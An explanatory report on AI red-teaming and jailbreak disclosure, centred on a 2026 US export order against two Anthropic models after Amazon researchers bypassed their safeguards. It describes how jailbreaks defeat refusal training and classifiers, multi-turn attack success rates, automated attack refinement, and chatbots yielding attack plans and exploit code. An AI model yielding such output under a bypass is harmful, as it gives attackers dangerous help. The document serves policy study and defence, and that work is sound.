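# Red-team reports as grounds for government action against a released AI model

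## What a red-team report is and who writes one

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI model, or the safeguards around it, to find harmful behaviour before someone else exploits it. A red-team report describes what the testers tried, which version of the model they tested, what resulted, and what they think it shows. Developers (the companies that train and release models) use these reports to fix their products. Governments also read them, and in June 2026 the US government put export controls on two models from the American developer Anthropic after officials learned of a report by researchers at Amazon.

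The term comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" played against an enemy "red team". *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how cybersecurity adopted the practice. Skilled hackers try to break into a particular physical or digital target, and it is usually clear whether they succeeded. The term is less precise in AI, where many people use it for any group that tries to make a model produce unwanted output. *AI Red Teaming* (2023), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, uses a wider definition that also covers the data, infrastructure and applications around a model. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* compares the work to stress-testing airbags, seatbelts and brakes. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because people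 who test AI models still disagree about what counts as a failure, whereas car makers know what a failed brake is.

### Safeguards and the ways past them

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Claude Fable 5, one of the two Anthropic models in the June case, has several layers of them. Anthropic lists safety training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests; classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers they flag as dangerous; access controls, which limit who may use what; and monitoring of past conversations for signs of misuse. The other model, Claude Mythos 5, is the same underlying system with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners.

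A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a bookseller runs a chatbot that must never give away the ending of a detective novel. The bookseller trains the chatbot to decline questions about endings, then adds a classifier that checks every answer and blocks any that names the culprit. A customer who gets the name anyway by phrasing a question oddly has found a jailbreak. The jailbreak is narrow if the phrasing works for only one novel, and universal if it works for every novel in the shop.

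Published definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal when the same added text draws out prohibited answers to many different requests, even in unrelated domains. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) requires a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours, and such a class could lie wholly within cybersecurity. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how well different models resist jailbreaks, requires the jailbreak to succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one domain of misuse. The same technique can meet one of these definitions and fail another, so "no universal jailbreak" means little unless the writer says which definition applies.

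Anthropic also deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The bookseller might likewise set its chatbot to withhold even the number of chapters, in case that gives something away. A customer who tricked the chatbot into revealing the number would have bypassed the safeguard without spoiling the book.

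### Three claims that need separate evidence

Testers who report a jailbreak may claim any of three things: that they bypassed a safeguard, that the output was dangerous, and that an attacker could not have got the same output elsewhere. Proof that they bypassed the safeguard does not establish that the output was dangerous or that it was unavailable elsewhere.

The bypass is usually the easiest to establish, since a transcript can show it, though people argue even about that. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that within days of Fable 5's launch, a security researcher publicly claimed to have broken its controls, and Anthropic replied that the demonstration had not got past its classifiers. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* explains that persuading a model not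 to refuse is different from defeating a separate classifier. The distinction suits Anthropic, but it is real, because a tester who has removed one layer has not shown that the others will fail.

Judging whether an output is dangerous takes someone who knows the field and can tell whether it is correct and complete enough to do harm. Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, a loss that researchers call the "jailbreak tax". *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) finds that this tax shrinks substantially as models become more capable. A bypass of a recent model is therefore more likely to yield something usable than a bypass of an old one, though any particular answer may still be wrong or incomplete.

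Capability gain, also known as uplift, is what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the baseline of other available models and tools. If any encyclopedia names the culprit, the bookseller's leaky chatbot gives customers nothing they couldn't already get. Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it, would have been a grave matter. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would provide no capability gain, even though the model would do the same thing.

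A report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, supports the three claims unequally: it demonstrates the bypass, has expert support with some gaps for the danger, and does not measure the capability gain. In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and each, after some refusals, supplied information that could help someone plan a violent attack. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO had experts review the output, and they confirmed that the main elements would work. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports flaws, including inaccurate maps and overlooked physical barriers, and GAO did not test every instruction. Anthropic then questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over ordinary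 internet searches. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

The dispute over the Amazon report is similar. Anthropic accepts that the researchers got past a safeguard, but says the output was routine defensive work of the kind its safety margin blocks. Anthropic, which has a stake in the dispute, also says its own tests showed that less capable models, including its Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws.

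### What a usable report contains

Anthropic says that the AI industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, whereas software security has a common scoring system for ordinary flaws. An official who wants to check a report's claims needs, at the least:

- The exact model version, its settings and the date of the test. The technology company Cisco attacked 15 models and found that a single setting, the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, cut the attackers' success rate from 88% by roughly half, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).
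- The access level. A tester may have had an ordinary consumer account or a special version with some safeguards switched off, and a bypass that depends on special access says little about what the public can do.
- The number of attempts and the length of each conversation. In Cisco's tests Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave way to about 18% of single-message attacks and to 73% of attacks that ran over several messages. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite moved in the opposite direction. GAO ran one test per chatbot, and MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that it agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance.
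- Full logs of prompts and answers. OpenAI objected that GAO did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added, a question that only the logs can settle. GAO kept its prompts out of the public report so that nobody could repeat the exercise. A checker would have to see them in private.
- How the testers judged success: who or what decided that an answer was harmful, and where the threshold lay.
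- The comparison models and tools, with results on the same task at about the same date.

Reports of no successful attacks need these particulars just as much. *AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, either by random search or with expert guidance. Yet CNAS reports that the British government's testers found one within six hours in April 2026. The two teams may have used different definitions or attacked different versions of the safeguards, or one team may have been more skilled. Skill matters, since on the two models that were susceptible, the leaderboard's expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as its random search.

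### Who writes them, and with what access

The developer's own team has the most access. It can run the model with or without each safeguard and can study real use. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to research jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Anthropic's classifiers, credits two named people with attacking the system that their colleagues had built. It also thanks outside testers, including two government institutes.

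The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but documents from the June case call it CAISI.

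CAISI relies largely on developers' consent. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations that concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI's 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover assessments after release as well as before, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

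Outsiders see only part of what CAISI finds. In June 2026, administration officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments, according to sources cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt does not seem to have been total, since NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released that August.

The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for cyber, chemical and biological misuse and for autonomous capabilities. It also tests how well their safeguards work. AISI claims "priority access to top models" for its staff, but its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* shows that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is also voluntary. Such testers can find problems that a developer's staff have dismissed. According to CyberScoop's account of OpenAI's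 work with NIST, OpenAI's engineers at first thought two flaws in one of its agents were useless to an attacker. Researchers then combined the flaws with a known hijacking technique, which could have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computers the agent was using.

Contracted evaluators are private organisations that test models at the developer's invitation, usually on versions the developer chooses and often before release. Cunningham and colleagues name the company HackerOne, which organises outside hackers to look for flaws, and the research organisation FAR.AI.

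Customers and business partners get access to a model through their business relationship with the developer. Amazon, for example, sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and belongs to Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shares Mythos 5 with partners for defensive work. Such a partner has access to the released product and sometimes to a less restricted version, and it also has its own commercial interests.

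Independent researchers mostly have the same access as any customer. They cannot see why a classifier blocked a request or compare the guarded model with an unguarded one, but they can show what an ordinary user could do. They can now submit suspected jailbreaks of Fable 5 through Anthropic's HackerOne programme. Sometimes a government body brings such researchers together. At a two-day NIST exercise in October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, though NIST never published the report. GAO, although a government agency, also worked from the outside. It used the consumer versions then available and did not tell the developers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026).

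### Why testing continues after release

A released model keeps changing after it is tested. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by the end of the month it had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. In biology, the company later narrowed what it blocks, so that far fewer benign requests are stopped, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. A report from launch week may therefore overstate the product's current weaknesses in one field and miss new ones in another.

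Far more people also attack a model once it is public. Anthropic says that government, private and internal teams spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before it released the model to hundreds of millions of people. Attack methods improve too. According to CNAS, more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak against Anthropic's defences in January 2026. In February, UK AISI developed an automated method that refines an attack using only the system's visible responses, and jailbreaks became easier to find again.

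Developers say that no current model resists every jailbreak, and Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible". Companies have an interest in officials regarding jailbreaks as normal, but parties without that interest agree with them. UK AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, even as those safeguards improved, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. CNAS explains that a model learns from examples where to draw the line between refusing and answering, so the line is only approximate and attackers can look for the places where it is wrong. Better training data makes the line more accurate, and good defences can make the search slow and difficult.

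## How the Fable 5 report led to an export order in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By the night of Friday 12 June, no customer could use either model. Most of what the public knows about those four days comes from officials and company insiders who spoke to reporters anonymously, and each side had a motive to make the other look unreasonable. The dates are fairly certain, but it is less clear who asked whom for what, and in which order.

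### What the government knew before the release

Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that US government testers and UK AISI helped red-team Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*) that Anthropic had notified the government of the 9 June launch date several times and that the government did not object.

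Other accounts say the government approved the model, which is a stronger claim than saying it did not object. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic claims it had the government's explicit approval. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times report, cites people close to the matter who say that agencies within the Commerce Department tested the model and approved it days before launch. These claims of approval come from Anthropic and unnamed people.

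It is also unclear what an approval would have meant. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. The order gave officials no means of stopping a release. The agencies had until August to create a formal process for assessing models' cyber capabilities. Several sources told FOX Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case. Officials later complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. Anthropic had welcomed the order, but The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* points out that the company released Fable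 5 before the review process existed.

### Earlier quarrels

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the hostility to a contract dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 3 March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before given an American business. Anthropic is challenging the designation in court.

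The next dispute was over who could use Mythos. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations due to get access, and the administration approved it. The company then told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report summarised by Herrera and Nolan. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Some outlets named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The White House told Axios that it first threatened export controls over this firm, but a source close to Anthropic said the company cut off the firm's access without being threatened. Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that officials considered controls at that point and held off once Anthropic had cut off access.

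According to the same Post report, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes the Post's disclosure that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper. The Post's account takes some of the responsibility off Amazon, since it suggests the government had nearly decided to act already. That is no reason to think the account false, and the White House's own talk of an earlier threat partly supports it. If the account is right, at least one agency already wanted export controls when Amazon's finding reached the government.

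It is less clear whether the Pentagon dispute played any part. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, denied that it did. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth linked the order to the dispute on X, writing that each passing day proved his department right to have thrown the company out. His post shows that he was pleased with the order, but it doesn't establish that he was involved in it.

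### Amazon's warning

In the week Fable 5 launched, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. They told Anthropic first, according to both the Financial Times and Herrera and Nolan.

Accounts differ on what happened next. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had a call with White House officials on Thursday 11 June about something else. He mentioned the finding, and the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-driven attacks could endanger the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and also told him that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers.

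Cai and Haslett (2026) give a different origin in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico report. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told them that the company was responding to an administration request for feedback. Amazon's public statement suggests this but does not confirm it. A spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's counsel on security risks and that it does not share the details. The two versions could both be true if officials had asked Amazon for its general view of the new model and Jassy had a specific answer. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that it remains unclear whether anyone in government had asked Amazon to test Fable 5. The date is less doubtful, although the Financial Times puts Jassy's conversation on Friday. Politico, Axios, and Herrera and Nolan, drawing on sources in the administration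 and around Amazon, all report that Amazon raised the matter on Thursday.

Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Administration officials went further, telling FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had each been testing the release and had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos. This would strongly corroborate Amazon's report if the five had each found the workaround independently, but would add very little if their executives had only heard Amazon's news and were worried by it. Neither outlet names the other companies. Anthropic said on 12 June that, as far as it understood, the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

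### Friday 12 June, hour by hour

On Friday morning Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, called a meeting of senior White House officials. Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, attended, and Bessent joined remotely. Officials also had the NSA review Amazon's findings. A White House official told Politico that officials then felt they had "proof". *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), a Wired report, says more precisely that the agency believed someone could strip away Fable 5's guardrails. That confirms the guardrails could be bypassed, but it doesn't show that the bypass was dangerous or that it gave users any added capability.

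The rest of the day went roughly as follows, in Eastern time:

- About noon: officials first asked for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to a person close to the company. Two officials say they heard that he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic calls this "absolutely false" and says it offered other senior leaders in the meantime.
- About 1 p.m.: the government telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat, according to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios. Amodei was on the phone with officials by about 1:15.
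- Over three calls: Amodei argued with roughly half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Bessent told him that he was making a "bad decision", according to a senior White House official.
- 5:21 p.m.: Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic.
- About 10 p.m.: users lost access to Fable 5.

The Decoder reports that the 90-minute deadline began after the letter. That is probably a mistake, because The Decoder relies on Axios, which reports that the deadline ran from 1 p.m., and a source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the government made the demand in its initial call. By Axios's timing, the deadline expired at about 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the letter arrived.

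The gap may explain why the two sides remember the day so differently. The senior White House official said that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied, in an update to Cai and Haslett's report, that there was never any begging, only a declared deadline. Officials may well have set a deadline and then spent hours urging Anthropic to cooperate. But an Axios source on the government's side said the persuasion started early on Friday, which is hard to reconcile with a first request for Amodei at noon unless officials had been talking to somebody else at the company.

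Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before it let either model go to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States, some of them Anthropic employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Two news agencies that saw the letter read it differently. Bloomberg, in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reports that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Both reports can be right if Lutnick named a type of risk but offered no facts to show that it had arisen, which is how Anthropic describes the letter.

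In principle, American users could have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company switched them off for everyone.

### The government's case

Officials had a stronger case than many of their critics acknowledged. Sacks wrote on X the next day that a "highly credible" partner, trusted by both Anthropic and the government, had found a jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused. The NSA had confirmed that the bypass worked, and other companies were calling with their own concerns.

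Anthropic had said in April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and officials had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards. If a tester could get through those safeguards in three days, officials had no quick way of knowing how much further the next person would get, and the public already had access to the model. A few days offline would lose Anthropic money and goodwill, but a successful attack on a bank or a power grid might be impossible to undo. One official told Axios that other models on the market were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. This partly answers Anthropic's point that rival models could find the same flaws, because officials also worried about what else the bypass might allow.

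Anthropic's response to the finding seems to have mattered as much as the finding itself. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company's position "at the outset" was that it would do nothing because the issue was not real. Another said none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An official added that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. This last complaint is weak because Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that possibility at launch, and every model on sale carries the same risk.

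A bigger weakness in the case is that officials gave different reasons for it. On the Friday night, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its national security systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). By the weekend, Sacks was saying that the controls would be lifted once Anthropic fixed the flaw, and a US official told the Financial Times that a patch could settle the matter. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter for another motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear how the White House had learned of this, and Anthropic said that officials never raised it in their conversations about the jailbreak and the order.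 Gizmodo takes the suspicion to be the old dispute about the Korean firm. A patch would address Sacks's reason, but not the unhardened government systems or concerns about a customer's connections.

### Anthropic's answer

Besides pointing to what rival models could do, Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and that the flaws found with it were minor and already known. It disagreed that such a finding should lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. Anthropic thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is set by Congress, transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

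Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics and that the government gave it only "verbal evidence" of a potential narrow jailbreak. But in the same statement, the company said it had watched a demonstration and reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. Since Amazon had gone to Anthropic first, the company probably knew the substance of the finding by Friday. However, no official had told it that this was the finding in question or why it amounted to a threat. Anthropic could therefore start on a fix, but it could not tell whether the fix would satisfy the government.

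Sacks says Amodei refused to fix the flaw, but people close to Anthropic say the company never refused. Officials who spoke to Politico gave a milder account, in which Amodei asked for more time and information and made no commitment to pull the model. He also told them that a specific bypass did not carry the risk of a broad one. Most likely, he disputed how serious the flaw was and declined to withdraw the model that afternoon. The only sources for the claim that he would not fix it at all are Sacks and people who were angry with Amodei. Security experts told the Financial Times that fixing this kind of problem takes weeks of research, so a demand to fix or withdraw the model within 90 minutes was in practice a demand to withdraw it.

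Anthropic's account also shifted somewhat. Axios reported that on the Friday, Anthropic officials maintained that Amazon's result showed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By 30 June Anthropic was calling the result a borderline bypass of the safeguards and had trained a new classifier to stop it. It also acknowledged that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company had not mentioned in its 12 June statement. Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, but government officials who already thought the company dismissive would not have been reassured to learn of the code later.

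### From the shutdown to the partial return

Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. DW later reported more than 170 signatories. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, with Cairncross present. By Tuesday the talks had ended, and the controls were still in place.

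The government's demands were part of the difficulty. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that it insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. By 18 June, Politico was reporting a more workable plan in which the two sides would restore access and jointly develop a way to judge which future jailbreaks posed a serious danger.

In an interview published on 19 June, President Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that Amodei had responded very quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). He was describing the company's conduct after the order, so he did not strictly contradict the charge that it had been dismissive before. But his praise undercut his own officials, including a senior official who had used the word "recklessness" to FOX Business.

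The shutdown also hurt the government, including the NSA, which had vouched for Amazon's finding. According to an official cited by Defense One (2026), the agency's red teams could no longer use Mythos for testing because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials while Amodei took a hands-off role. People familiar with the talks said this had reduced the friction. On Friday 26 June Lutnick wrote again, saying that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the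 list "at any time". He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place but did not explain what had changed.

The letter left Fable 5 under restriction, so the more heavily guarded model, in which Amazon had found the bypass, stayed offline after its less guarded twin had begun to return. This makes sense if the decision depended on who would have access, since Lutnick could approve a list of known defenders but not the general public. On 27 June, Axios reported in *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) that other agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to release but that the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to agree.

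### The terms on which access returned

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June. FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post on X, which referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. In export control, diversion means that goods reach someone they were not meant for. Frenkel and Swanson report that he told Anthropic by letter that it had taken steps to address the risks "in close coordination with the US government". Fable 5 came back worldwide on Wednesday 1 July. Mythos 5 came back only for a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about the rest of its Glasswing partners, at home and abroad.

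The technical change Anthropic describes is the new classifier. The company also says that researchers at CAISI, a government body, tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's paraphrase of CAISI's view. If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, the people in government best placed to judge them did not share the alarm that led to the model being taken offline.

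Anthropic also published four commitments, some of which continue work it was already doing:

- Access before release. For models that push forward what AI can do in areas relevant to national security, chosen government partners will get earlier and wider access, both to the model and to its safeguards. Anthropic staff will work alongside the government's testers.
- Information about safeguards. When Anthropic learns of a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the government and hand over its new safeguards for independent testing. It will show officials its threat intelligence reports before publication and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that the 2 June order sets up.
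- Joint research. Anthropic will assign dedicated teams to the government's priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- A common standard. It will work with the government and with competitors on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all the leading developers.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June tied the end of the restrictions to promises by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a Reuters report cited by DW. The version of the promises that Anthropic published sets no deadlines or penalties. It does not specify the number of days for early access or define a "significant" jailbreak, although the company was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The second commitment is the most relevant to what went wrong in June, because it gives the developer a way to report a finding like Amazon's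 to the government that does not depend on a chief executive's telephone call.

### Questions in Congress

On 18 June, while the models were still offline, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick. They asked what analysis officials had done before imposing the controls, whether Anthropic's system could do anything that other AI tools could not, and whether other developers should expect the same treatment. They wanted answers by the end of the following week.

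In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary who runs the department's export-control bureau, answered questions about the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He had joined some of the calls with Amodei on 12 June. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, which he attributed to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he replied that such assessments belong to CAISI, elsewhere in the department. His reply does not establish that CAISI assessed Amazon's finding in the single day between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter. If the Financial Times' sources are right, agencies in the same department had cleared the model only days earlier.

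Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review. He said none was needed because the government had acted through a letter to one company, and such letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that major policy was increasingly being made in private letters rather than in rules that apply to everyone. Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the June order.

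## Who is told of a finding, and in what order

Amazon told Anthropic about its finding first, and told US officials within days. Software security has a long-standing custom called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. AI developers have borrowed parts of this custom for jailbreaks, but they have mostly left out the deadline and have not settled when a government should be told.

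### How software security does it

Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone can get into a popular home router without the password. If she announces this at once, criminals can use it before the owners can protect themselves. If she tells only the manufacturer, it may do nothing for years. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise, and it usually runs like this:

1. The researcher privately reports the flaw to the vendor (the company that makes or maintains the product), with enough detail to reproduce it.
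2. The vendor acknowledges the report, checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
3. Both sides keep the finding secret for an agreed period, the embargo.
4. The vendor prepares a fix, and the researcher may check that it works.
5. They publish the flaw together with the fix, and owners install the update.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University, helps finders and vendors through these steps. Its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* reduces coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: What should I do with this knowledge? Who else needs to know what, and when?

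The embargo needs a deadline, because without one a vendor can leave the flaw unfixed for as long as it stays secret. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the deadline at 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious. It tells vendors what it plans to publish and negotiates another date with them when necessary.

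CERT/CC is most useful when one flaw affects many companies, such as those that build on the same component, because a lone researcher would struggle to keep them all to one timetable. CERT/CC first tries to verify the report and decides whether to help. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are stretched. If it accepts, it contacts the vendors and plans a public notice. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* says that when a vendor stops replying, some researchers warn it and then publish anyway, but they can ask CERT/CC to try to reach it instead. Involving more people makes a leak more likely, and the risk grows the longer they hold the secret.

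Governments have no fixed place in this sequence. CERT/CC's guide lists five main roles: finder, reporter, vendor, coordinator and deployer (whoever has to install the fix). A government agency can fill any of them, but none includes the power to take a product off the market, so the custom offers little guidance on when to tell someone who has that power.

### What changes when the flaw is a jailbreak

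A software patch usually fixes the flaw it was written for. It is harder to tell whether a flaw in a model has been fixed because, as Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI*, models lack distinct exploited and unexploited states. The high success rate that Anthropic reports for its new classifier covers only the technique as Amazon described it, not the variants somebody might try next. An embargo that lasts "until the flaw is fixed" could therefore continue indefinitely.

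Developers and researchers disagree about how quickly jailbreaks can be fixed. Google has said that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave reply in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. Both views may be right if defenders can quickly block one class but attackers can quickly find another.

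Models are easier to repair than routers in one respect, because most of the leading ones run on the developer's own servers, so a fix reaches every user at once without anyone installing it. But evidence can disappear. Users often cannot see which version they are using, and a finder may be unable to reproduce a flaw once the developer has changed the system.

A jailbreak may also work on rival models. When a software flaw affects several vendors, CERT/CC can help coordinate the response. But Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The finder has to tell each company separately, using forms that overlap but don't match. One form has fields for 7 pieces of information and another for 53.

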